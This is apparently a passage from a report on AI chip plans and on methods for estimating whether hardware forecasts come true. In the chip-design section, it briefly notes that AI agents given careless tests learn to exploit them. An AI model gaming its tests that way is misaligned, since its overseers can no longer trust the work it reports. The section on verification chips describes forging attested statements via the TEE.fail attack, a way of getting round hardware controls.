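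Sohu's design fixed the order of operations in a transformer but kept the weights in ordinary memory. A customer could load a new transformer with different weights or a different size, but could not run older kinds of image-recognition network or the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. Etched wrote that if state-space models or some other design replaced transformers, "our chips will be useless". It thought this unlikely because, like Hooker, it believed that models succeed when they suit the hardware, and that chips like Sohu would make transformers even harder to displace.

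Two years later, Etched presented a different product. According to Etched (2026), its systems run DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba, and can support "models of all shapes". Mamba is a state-space model, the kind that was supposed to make the earlier chip useless. Etched has evidently moved towards general-purpose hardware, which protects its customers if models change but gives up part of the original reason for expecting a twentyfold gain.

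With the new design, Etched also gives a different account of what limits GPUs. Its *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) explains that when all their multipliers are busy, AI chips overheat and have to slow their clocks. Filling the spare area with more multipliers would make that worse. Etched therefore runs its arithmetic circuits at less than half the usual voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the energy per switch to a quarter but slows the transistors, so the chip uses more multipliers to make up the speed. Etched says the chip can run models with a trillion parameters at more than 80 percent of its peak speed.

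Outsiders cannot yet check Etched's performance claims. The company reports over $1 billion in contracts, but eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) objects that it has not named the customers, disclosed the terms or released third-party benchmark results. Etched responds that early customer tests show leading speed and efficiency, and it promised figures and the first racks for the summer of 2026. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Etched, says in *Partnering with Etched* that the company had its first cluster running within 40 days.

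Etched also lost much of its planned lead over the two years. An H100 has a rated peak of about 2 petaflops on eight-bit numbers, and a Rubin GPU has almost 17. By that measure, a chip equal to 20 H100s would equal about 2.4 Rubins, which just passes Yu's twofold rule. Etched's 2024 complaint that GPUs "haven't gotten better, they've gotten bigger" was fair for Blackwell, whose dies were hardly faster than the H100's, but each Rubin die is about four times as fast as the H100's.

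### Taalas's chips with a model built in

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, goes further and builds the weights into the chip. A processor has to use every weight of an ordinary language model to write one token. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion weights, which take up 8 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's B200 can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it can write at most about 1,000 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is.

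Taalas's HC1 chip avoids reading the weights from separate memory by storing them right beside the circuits that use them. It keeps them in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are fixed at the factory by the pattern of the metal wires. Ordinary rewritable memory on the chip holds the conversation so far. According to 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026), it also holds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model for a task. An owner can change the adapters but not the eight billion weights in the ROM.

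In the February 2026 launch statement *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, claimed that the company's existing chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, at a twentieth of the cost to build and a tenth of the power. CNX Software tried the public demonstration and saw 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second on typical questions, though the speed readings came from the demonstration itself (*Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s*, 2026). heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* noted at the launch that no third party had made independent measurements.

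How much faster the chip is than a GPU depends on who tells it:

- 28 times, against the 594 tokens a second that Taalas measured on a B200, in ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200*
- 48 times, against an unnamed Nvidia GPU, in the account on 凤凰网
- 73 times, against the older H200, in SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026)

These ratios don't compare costs, because a GPU usually serves many users at once, reading each weight once and using it for all their tokens. If a B200 kept 30 percent of its eight-bit multipliers busy, it would have enough arithmetic for more than 80,000 tokens a second on this model across all users. Taalas gives a speed per user but no total for the chip. The HC1 is clearly better for someone who needs one answer immediately, but the published speeds don't show which chip is cheaper for a busy service.

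The HC1 also runs a worse copy of the model. To fit everything on one chip, Taalas cut most weights to three bits and the rest to six. Bajic concedes that this lowers quality, and kaitchup, a contractor who worked on the model for Taalas, writes in the blog post *Taalas HC1* that it "clearly impacts model quality". Taalas plans to use four-bit numbers in its second generation, HC2.

Customers who want a newer model need new chips. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, noted that the model dated from July 2024 and guessed that Taalas needs a long time to put a new one into silicon. Taalas says it needs two months, because only two of the chip's hundred or so layers differ from one model to the next.

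Even if a hardwired chip arrives two months after its model, its useful life is short. If customers switch models every year, the chip works for ten months, while a GPU might work for 48. To break even with the GPU, the hardwired chip has to deliver 4.8 times as much computing per dollar in each month of use. A twentyfold cost advantage, if real, would be ample, but a fivefold one would barely be enough. Customers who want the best available model may switch more than once a year, which would raise the break-even point.

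Running large models on these chips is still only planned. HC2 should hold about 20 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion would need about 50 chips, all of which would become obsolete together. The contractor's figure of 12,000 tokens a second for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, comes from a simulation.

In August, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, and it intends to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). According to one report, the GPUs would process the user's prompt and the Taalas chips would generate the answer. In November, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) said that nobody yet knew how AMD would fit the chips into its range. Nvidia had already licensed the designs of another fast-inference company, Groq, for a reported $20 billion. If this continues, special-purpose chips may reach customers as parts of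 a GPU maker's system instead of as rivals to it. The GPU maker's existing software and customers would then help with the adoption problem that ruined Symbolics.

### Computing with light

A photonic processor multiplies by dimming light. It encodes a number as the brightness of a beam, splits the beam into two paths, and delays one slightly. When the paths rejoin, the waves partly cancel, and the size of the delay sets how much light gets through. If the number is 0.6 and the delay lets half the light pass, the output is 0.3. A detector adds up the light from many such beams. The multiplication itself uses almost no energy and takes only as long as light needs to cross the chip. But the processor has to convert every input from digital to analog and then to light, and convert every result back. It also cannot store light.

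Lightmatter, an American company, showed a test chip in 2020 and planned to sell a photonic computing card in autumn 2021. Its main business later became using light to carry data between ordinary chips. Its best published computing result came in 2025. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, Ahmed and colleagues ran standard networks for recognising images, processing text and playing Atari games, with accuracy close to that of digital hardware. This was a real advance because earlier photonic devices had mostly handled only toy problems.

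The energy figures are less impressive. The processor did 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. An H100's rated peak for 16-bit numbers works out to 1.4 trillion per joule, but GPUs run well below their peak, so the two may be about equal in practice. Although the processor's multiplications used almost no energy, the whole machine had no clear advantage.

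The German company Q.ANT has got further commercially, installing a photonic server at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich in July 2025 for researchers to test. Light has worked much better for moving data than for computing, because moving data involves no arithmetic and so avoids calculation errors. Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optics in 2025.

### Analog arithmetic in memory

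Analog in-memory chips add currents on a shared wire, as Mead's neuromorphic circuits did, but usually run ordinary neural networks without spikes. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies each input as a voltage, and the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, the wire carries 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamps, the sum of the two products. A large grid does thousands of these calculations at once without moving any weights. The difficulties are noise, cells whose conductance drifts over time, and the converters that turn each current back into a digital number, which can use more energy than the grid.

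IBM has published some of the most careful measurements of analog AI chips. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio et al., 2023) reports up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about four times an H100's rated figure for eight-bit numbers. Accuracy on a standard transcription task was close to that of software. But some digital steps ran on other hardware, and the network's 45 million weights took five chips. At that density, Llama 3.1 8B would need about 900 chips.

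Start-ups promise much more. Mythic, which stores weights in flash memory, ran out of money in November 2022, recovered, and raised $125 million in December 2025, claiming 100 times the energy efficiency of a GPU. In May 2025, EnCharge AI announced a laptop chip that it says performs over 200 trillion operations a second on 8.25 watts, or about 24 trillion per joule. Both figures come from the makers and cover arithmetic, which uses only part of a computer's energy.

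d-Matrix, the company that has reached volume production, gave up analog computing. Its Corsair chip computes inside its memory with digital circuits, which avoids noise and drift. Converge Digest's *d-Matrix Ramps Corsair AI Inference Platform into Full Production* reports that d-Matrix was starting full production of Corsair in June 2026, seven years after the company was founded.

### Chips that compute with noise

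Many AI programs need random samples. An image generator, for example, starts from noise and repeatedly picks likely adjustments. A digital chip has to calculate its random numbers, while thermodynamic and probabilistic chips get them from the random motion of electrons.

Extropic's circuits, called p-bits, flip at random between 0 and 1, and a control voltage sets the fraction of time each spends at 1. If a p-bit's neighbours raise its voltage when they are 1, the grid drifts towards patterns in which neighbours tend to match. Training adjusts the strength of these connections until the patterns resemble, say, pictures of shoes.

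Extropic drew attention for a claimed 10,000-fold saving in energy. The figure comes from a simulation in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič and colleagues, 2025). They modelled a chip, using measurements from small test circuits, and estimated the energy it would need to generate 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, a task nobody buys hardware for. They compared this with GPUs running other small image generators of similar quality. Extropic had a small prototype in October 2025 and planned a chip with about 250,000 p-bits, the Z1, for 2026. For harder work, the paper proposes combining such chips with ordinary neural networks, which would limit the saving. If those networks used 1 percent of the original energy, the total saving could not exceed a factor of 100.

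Normal Computing uses noise to do linear algebra. The method works like a ball attached to a spring and jostled by random kicks. A stiffer spring keeps the ball closer to the centre, and with kicks of the right strength, the variance of its position is exactly 1 divided by the stiffness. Measuring the variance with a stiffness of 4 therefore estimates 1/4. Many connected springs can invert a whole matrix in the same way, and the company uses electrical circuits in place of springs. More precise answers take longer, since halving the statistical error requires four times as many samples.

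*Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications* (Melanson et al., 2025) describes such a device, built from eight circuits on a printed board and used to invert eight-by-eight matrices. A laptop does that in microseconds, so the board showed that the method works but not that it has an advantage over ordinary computers. In August 2025 Normal announced that it had finished designing its first chip, CN101, and aimed for up to 1,000 times better energy efficiency on some tasks. It planned successors for image generation in 2026 and for video in about 2028.

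Unconventional AI had the most money, having raised $475 million in December 2025 to build computers as efficient as the brain by using the physics of circuits directly. It had no chip to test at the time. Its founder, Naveen Rao, had sold an earlier chip start-up, Nervana, to Intel. In 2020 Intel dropped Nervana's processors in favour of those of another company it had bought.

### Data centres in orbit

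Satellites in the right orbit get sunlight almost all the time, which makes space attractive to companies that cannot get enough electricity on the ground. In February 2026 Elon Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. This is an adoption claim with a deadline of early 2029.

Engineers have shown that AI chips work in orbit. The start-up Starcloud launched an H100 in November 2025 and used it to run a small language model and train a tiny one. Google fired protons at one of its TPUs and found that the memory, the most sensitive part, began to show irregularities only at almost three times the dose it would receive in five years in orbit behind shielding. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

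Google's engineers estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram before space could compete with the price of power on the ground. They thought this might happen by the mid-2030s, several years later than Musk's date. Getting rid of heat would add to the cost, because a satellite can only radiate it away. An ideal flat panel at 20 °C radiates about 840 watts per square metre of panel, counting both faces, so one 600-kilowatt Kyber rack would need a panel of more than 700 square metres.

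### Chips that prove how they are used

Some researchers want AI chips that can prove to an outsider where they are or what they have computed, so that governments could check compliance with export rules or agreements on training large models. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already have the basic mechanism, a secret key with which they can sign statements about the software they are running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a casing that reveals or resists tampering, to block work that breaks agreed rules. This was an engineering goal when the paper was written, and no commercial product had achieved it.

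Nvidia opposes compulsory controls of this kind, and argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a way in. Supporters reply that a chip can report its location without having an off switch. A harder problem is that an owner who wants to cheat might be able to fake the report. In October 2025 an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing under $1,000 to read secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. An attacker could then forge the signed statements on which Nvidia's system also relies. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which the owner of a data centre always has.

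### The plans side by side

| Plan | Claim and its date | Kind | Measured result | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | On sale in late 2026 (2025) | Machine | $20 billion of sales in a quarter | Use at scale, on time |
| Nvidia Kyber rack | On sale in late 2027 (2025) | Machine | None | Analysts expect 2028 |
| TSMC A14 | 20 percent denser, in 2028 (2025) | Component | None | In development |
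| imec "0.3 nm" | 2034 (2022), now 2038 (2026) | Component | None | Research target |
| Etched | One chip worth 20 H100s (2024) | Machine | Company cites customer tests, without figures | Working systems, early customers |
| Taalas HC1 | 17,000 tokens a second per user (2026) | Machine | 15,000 to 16,000 in an outsider's trial | Public demonstration |
| Lightmatter | Photonic computing card in 2021 (2020) | Machine | About 0.8 trillion operations per joule, by the company | Laboratory device |
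| Mythic | 100 times a GPU's efficiency (2025) | Machine | About 4 times, by IBM on its own analog chip | Maker's claim |
| Extropic | 10,000 times less energy (2025) | Machine | Small test circuits only | Simulation |
| Normal Computing | Up to 1,000 times the efficiency (2025) | Machine | Inverted 8-by-8 matrices, by the company | Laboratory device |
| Data centres in orbit | Cheapest AI computing by 2028 or 2029 (2026) | Adoption | One H100 ran small models | Demonstration |
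| Chips that enforce rules | Block work that breaks an agreement (2025) | Machine | Researchers forged signed statements from related systems | Signing on sale, enforcement proposed |

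## How to set a probability on a hardware plan

The plans of Nvidia, Taalas and Extropic each contain several claims, and a reader needs a separate probability for each one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down one claim, with a date, a threshold and a source that can settle it.
2. Look up how often comparable claims came true.
3. Adjust that rate for working hardware, independent tests, software and funding.
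4. Allow for delay, and for what rivals will be selling by then.
5. Compare the answer with an extrapolation of the trend.

The base rate depends mostly on what has to happen for the claim to come true. In the samples of past forecasts, it was about 76 percent for claims that a working system would exist and 12 percent for claims that sales would exceed $10 billion. Short-range forecasts of timing fell between the two.

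Adjustments work better in odds than in percentages. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.25. If evidence turns up twice as often for plans that succeed as for plans that fail, it doubles the odds to 0.5. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the new probability, 33 percent. The factors below are judgements, because nobody has enough cases to estimate them.

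| Evidence | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|
| Outsiders have used a working chip | 2 |
| Only a simulation or a small laboratory device exists | 1/4 |
| An outsider has measured the promised gain on a whole system | 2 |
| Customers can keep their programs | 2 |
| Customers must rewrite their programs | 1/2 |
| The maker has the money, and customers already pay for the same work | 1.5 |

The same evidence should count only once. A working chip attracts investors, so a reader who raises a plan's probability because the chip works, and again because investors funded it, may be counting the chip twice.

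The trend check can quickly expose an extravagant promise. If computing per dollar improves 22 percent a year, the trend gives about 7.3 times as much after ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 2.4. A promise of 100 times as much is three typical errors above the trend. It could still come true, but whoever makes it needs evidence that the trend will break.

### Comparing a plan with similar projects

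In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people planning a project study its details and ignore how similar projects turned out. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed their work into a method called reference-class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes its three steps: choose a class of past projects, find the spread of their outcomes, and place the new project within that spread.

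Kahneman illustrated the problem with a team writing a school curriculum. Its members, including the most experienced one, expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked that member how comparable teams had done. The colleague replied that about 40 percent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team took eight more years to finish.

A longer version of the method, in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), corrects the planner's own estimate by moving it towards the average of the class:

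corrected estimate = class average + r × (planner's estimate − class average)

Here r measures how well such estimates have predicted outcomes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a start-up promises a chip in two years, similar chips took four, and r is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 4 + 0.3 × (2 − 4), or 3.4 years. The correction works whether the planners were too optimistic or deliberately skewed the estimate to win funding. Outsiders often can't tell which is true of a hardware start-up.

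Planners nearly always believe their project is better than the average of its class. Flyvbjerg's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) accepts adjusting an estimate for this only if the adjustment passes a critical test of objectivity. For a chip, an adjustment based on a customer's measurement would pass, but one based on the founders' reputation probably would not.

The method is less reliable for new technology. *Delusion and Deception* acknowledges that it can miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent. For example, a reference class drawn up in 2010 would have contained nothing like the later use of GPUs for neural networks. The paper also calls choosing the class both an art and a science, and for computer hardware that choice can matter more than any later adjustment.

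### When the class has only five members

Five cases in this history were special-purpose designs that needed new software: ICOT's machines, Lisp machines, neuromorphic computers, and the Raw and vector IRAM processors of 1997. None became a standard product, so the observed success rate is zero, but five failures cannot show that success is impossible.

Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, handles this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With s successes in n cases:

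probability = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For no successes in five cases, the rule gives 1/7, or 14 percent. It assumes that before seeing any cases, the forecaster thought every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. On that assumption, the true rate still has a 5 percent chance of being above 39 percent.

The estimate also depends on which cases are included. Counting GPUs for AI and Google's TPU makes two successes in seven cases, for which the rule gives 33 percent. One reason to leave them out is that gamers had already paid for the GPU and Google was its own customer. Without them the rule gives 14 percent, or 8 percent if we add half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, which is another common choice. With so few cases, the base rate is best read as somewhere between 8 and 33 percent.

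### Multiplying the chances of each step

The other method is to split a plan into steps and multiply their probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used it to estimate the chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. The paper gave ten steps probabilities from 16 to 95 percent, which multiply to 0.4 percent. Two of the steps were about hardware. The paper put the chance that the cost of running such an AI would fall below $25 an hour at 16 percent, and the chance that industry would build enough chips and power plants at 46 percent.

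They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80 percent each give 11 percent, and ten at 95 percent give 60 percent, so a modest change in every step changes the result more than fivefold. They also warned against leaving out alternative paths and failing to make each probability conditional on the success of the earlier steps, and believed they had avoided both errors.

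The second error is easy to make when steps share a cause. Suppose a start-up must get its chip working, write the software, raise more money and win customers, and each step has a 50 percent chance. Multiplying gives 6 percent. But suppose half of all start-ups are strong, with an 80 percent chance at every step, and half are weak, with a 20 percent chance. Each step still succeeds half the time overall, but the chance that all four succeed is

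(0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) ÷ 2 = 21 percent

That is more than three times the simple product, because a company that passes the first step is probably one of the strong ones.

Alternative routes to success also raise the probability. If the company fails to write good software, a larger firm might buy it and supply its own. If that works half the time, the software step rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the product of all the steps rises from 6 to 9 percent. If three start-ups each have an independent 6 percent chance, there is a 17 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But if all three depend on the same unsolved problem, such as converting analog signals efficiently, the chance stays much closer to 6 percent, and treating them as independent makes the estimate too high.

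In 2015, the statistician Nate Silver made a well-known forecast of this kind. He listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each about a 50 percent chance, which implied an overall chance of under 2 percent. Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that figure wrong, since unlikely things happen. But after Trump had passed four stages, the method still implied only a 25 percent chance, while prediction markets stood at about 75 percent. The forum entry *multiple stage fallacy* includes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation that people who are reluctant to call any step 90 percent likely can make the product as low as they like by adding steps.

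Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps is still useful for finding the weakest step, because the plan can't be more likely to succeed than that step. The method works best with three or four steps and alongside an estimate based on similar projects. If the two estimates differ by more than a factor of about three, the likely causes are that the steps are correlated or that the similar projects were badly chosen.

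### Does the old record still apply?

Somebody could object that plans from the 1980s tell us little about an industry this rich. At its recent rate of sales, Nvidia's data-centre business brings in more revenue in nine hours than the whole Fifth Generation project cost, unadjusted for inflation. Demand is also better known. ICOT's planners had to guess that people would want millions of logical inferences, whereas AI companies already run matrix multiplications all day, and designers can test a new chip on that work in simulation before building it.

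But the same money also pays for better stock hardware. From the H100 of 2022 to the Rubin GPU of 2026, a GPU's rated peak speed on eight-bit numbers rose by about 71 percent a year, partly because newer packages hold two dies and draw more power. At that rate, a special chip's tenfold lead would last only 4.3 years. Start-ups also depend on TSMC and the few other advanced factories, so a better design alone would not get them enough capacity to supply a tenth of the market.

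AI-aided chip design could change the odds for a hardware plan by reducing the money and time needed to develop a chip. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months. The paper's AI agent started from a 219-word specification and produced the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours. It wrote the circuit description, tested it against a reference simulator, traced its own bugs and rearranged the circuits to meet timing. The processor ran at 1.48 GHz, slightly below the specified 1.6 GHz, and scored about as well as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011.

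The processor was also very simple, starting one instruction at a time, and it existed only as a layout. No factory can manufacture it, because it was designed with a 7-nanometre kit made for research. Krishna and colleagues sell this kind of automation, but they are publishing the circuit description so that others can check it.

In November 2026, *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reported a harder test, in which agents worked on an open processor core that Berkeley researchers had improved for more than ten years. Some agents each studied one part of the core and proposed a change. Others added these changes to the design, shortened the slowest circuits or merged good designs. In less than a month, the agents raised the work done per clock tick by 85 percent and the clock speed by 27 percent, which together made the core 2.34 times as fast on a standard set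 of programs. The core's area grew by 33 percent.

This is a large gain, and the core still runs its old programs, which Cui and colleagues checked by running 30 trillion instructions on reconfigurable chips that imitate the design exactly. They spent many months building the system, partly because agents given careless tests learn to exploit them. The clock figure comes from software estimates for an old 130-nanometre process. Earlier versions of the core were comparable to low-end phone processors, so some of the gain probably came from adopting techniques that industry already uses. An agent improving Nvidia's best chip would find fewer easy changes.

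Other projects leave more of the work to people. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested the design while a person set goals, approved the work and decided when to stop. Commercial vendors also sell "autonomous" agents, but Downing found in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) that they all still depend on the older design tools.

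An earlier dispute is a reason to compare such an agent with older methods. Google's AlphaChip uses machine learning to place large memory blocks on a chip, and Google has used it on several generations of TPU. Critics found that it did no better than older methods. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply from AlphaChip's developers, objected that the critics had not pre-trained it on other chips. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), in a version revised after Google released a pre-trained model, repeated the comparison using that model. On a test design with 532 blocks, simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, still produced shorter wiring in a fraction of the computing time. Google's use of AlphaChip in production is evidence that the tool is usable, but it doesn't establish that the older method would have done worse.

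Cheaper design would help low-volume chips most. In Thompson and Spanuth's formula, the number of sales needed to break even is proportional to the design cost. For a chip ten times as fast as stock hardware that improves 22 percent a year, cutting the design cost from $30 million to $3 million lowers the break-even number from 74,000 to 7,400. A $400 million design would need almost a million sales if the other costs stayed the same.

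Agents save a smaller share of the time than of the labour, because the factory takes as long as before. Suppose a chip takes 30 months, nine of them for making and testing the silicon. If agents do the other 21 months of work ten times as fast, the whole project takes about eleven months, making it 2.7 times as fast. Agents could also rewrite customers' software more cheaply, which would weaken the lock-in that ruined earlier machines. But incumbents have the same agents, and customers still have to trust the rewritten programs.

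### Evidence on the pace of AI research

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that the models' abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's tentative estimate that AI help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The speedup ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

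Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic also removed its analysis of bottlenecks.

The figure that applies best to hardware is how much labour has to speed up to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates roughly ten times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace without more computing power requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much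 as their labour, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to roughly ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. So even a tenfold gain in labour may only double progress when another input is scarce, and in chip making the scarce inputs include factories.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached a different result. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work. In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both can be true if AI was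 helping with many tasks before the overall pace changed. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so his remark deserves less weight than either assessment.

This evidence supports a modest upward adjustment for new designs that existing factories can make, which is partly why the table of adjustments uses a factor of 1.5. It gives much less support for an upward adjustment for a new kind of device, because the delay there usually comes from building and testing it. It counts against chips with a model built in, because faster progress makes each model obsolete sooner.

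### Three plans worked through

All the step probabilities and adjustment factors in these examples are judgements, and readers can replace them with their own.

**The estimated probability that Nvidia ships Rubin Ultra GPUs to a paying customer by the end of 2027, in any rack, is 71 percent.** The closest comparisons are Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin and TSMC's "3 nm" and "2 nm" processes, all of which met their recent dates. With four successes out of four, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6, or 83 percent, which is odds of 5 to 1. Those products already had working predecessors, customers and software, so having them doesn't raise Rubin Ultra's odds further. The reported delay of its Kyber rack could also hold up the chip, so the estimate halves the odds to 2.5 to 1, or 71 percent.

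For the other route, suppose there is an 85 percent chance that the chip needs no late redesign, a 90 percent chance that suppliers deliver memory and packaging in time, and a 90 percent chance that Nvidia has a rack ready for it. Multiplying these gives 69 percent. Nvidia's recent pace of about one release a year also points to 2027. A slightly different base rate or a larger deduction for the rack would change the answer by 10 or 20 percentage points, so a fair range is 50 to 80 percent.

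**Some company sells at least $1 billion of chips with a language model's weights built in, in a single year, by the end of 2030.** The base rate for special machines is 14 percent, or odds of 0.167. Three factors raise the odds: outsiders have tried Taalas's chip (times 2), customers could send it text as they would to any online model (times 2), and AMD has money and customers (times 1.5). Two factors lower them: customers keep moving to newer models (divided by 2), and four years is a short time to build a business (divided by 2). The result is odds of 0.25, or 20 percent.

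Multiplying the chances of each step gives a lower estimate. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that the second-generation chip works, a 65 percent chance that AMD sells it as a product, a 50 percent chance that the built-in model is good enough, and a 40 percent chance that sales then reach the $1 billion threshold. The product is about 10 percent. That is probably too low, because the steps are correlated and another company could reach the threshold instead. The trend check is encouraging, since $1 billion is only about 0.2 percent of Nvidia's current yearly rate of data-centre sales. A range of 10 to 30 percent seems reasonable.

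**Chips that calculate with light, analog currents or noise have about a 3 percent chance of supplying at least 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2035.** Chips that only use light to move data do not count, nor do digital chips that compute inside their memory. The 14 percent base rate is generous here, because it comes from machines that mostly used ordinary digital circuits. Several adjustments to the odds follow. Most of the devices are still in the laboratory or in simulation (divided by 4), and customers would have to adapt their programs (divided by 2). Money and demand help (times 1.5), and several technologies are competing, any of which could reach the 5 percent threshold (times 2). Reaching it would also require high production volume (divided by 2). The resulting odds are 0.031, or a probability of about 3 percent. Starting from 8 percent instead of 14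 gives a little under 2 percent.

Volume matters because total AI computing capacity is growing quickly. By the end of 2025, 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold. If that total only doubled every two years, far more slowly than in recent years, it would reach 640 million by the end of 2035. Five percent of that is 32 million, eight times the capacity of all Google's TPUs at the end of 2025. If new-physics chips reached the equivalent of 10,000 H100s by the end of 2028, their total would have to more than triple every year for the next seven years to reach 32 million.

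Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that one of these technologies clearly beats GPUs on a major AI task by 2030. If it does, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that it reaches volume production by 2032, and if that happens, a 15 percent chance that it reaches the share in time. Multiplying the three gives 1.5 percent. The estimated range is 1 to 5 percent.

Changing one input at a time moves the results of the comparison route as follows.

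| Plan | Change | Effect on the odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra | It has to ship in the Kyber rack | Divided by 10 | 71% to 20% |
| Rubin Ultra | The deadline moves to mid-2028 | Times 3 | 71% to 88% |
| Built-in model | An outsider confirms the twentyfold cost advantage | Times 2 | 20% to 33% |
| Built-in model | Customers change models every six months | Divided by 2 | 20% to 11% |
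| New physics | An outsider measures a tenfold energy saving on a complete language-model system by 2028 | Times 8 | 3% to 20% |
| New physics | The threshold falls to 1 percent of capacity | Times 2 | 3% to 6% |

In the six-month case, a Taalas chip would be useful for four months instead of ten, so to break even it would need to deliver twelve times as much computing per dollar as a GPU, instead of 4.8 times. The factor of eight for new physics removes the penalty for laboratory devices and adds the usual credit for an outside test. One good measurement would therefore count for more than any number of new simulations.

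### When an AI timeline depends on one plan

When an AI timeline includes a hardware plan, a reader should first redo the forecast without the plan. Suppose a forecaster expects some ability to need 1,000 times as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) and assumes a fixed budget. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If chips also give 22 percent more computing per dollar each year, effective computation grows 4.3-fold a year and takes 4.8 years to grow 1,000-fold.

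The effect of a hardware plan on a forecast depends as much on the rest of the model as on the plan. A new chip ten times as good as its rivals, available immediately, would bring the forecast date forward by 1.6 years. If that chip has a 3 percent chance of arriving, it shortens the expected wait by about 17 days. In a forecast with no progress in algorithms, the same chip would bring the date forward by 11.6 years, because chips would have to supply the whole 1,000-fold gain.

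That calculation assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace whatever happens to hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes instead that researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The paper's assumption rules out a rapid acceleration from software alone, and the paper calls it contestable, so it helps to run the calculation under each assumption.

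If the plan still matters after that, the forecast should give a separate date for each outcome. Suppose a timeline gives 2032 if the chip succeeds and 2040 if it fails, and the chip has a 20 percent chance of success. The weighted average is the middle of 2038, which is not the forecast date in either case. It is more useful to state both dates with their probabilities, and the test result that would change those probabilities.

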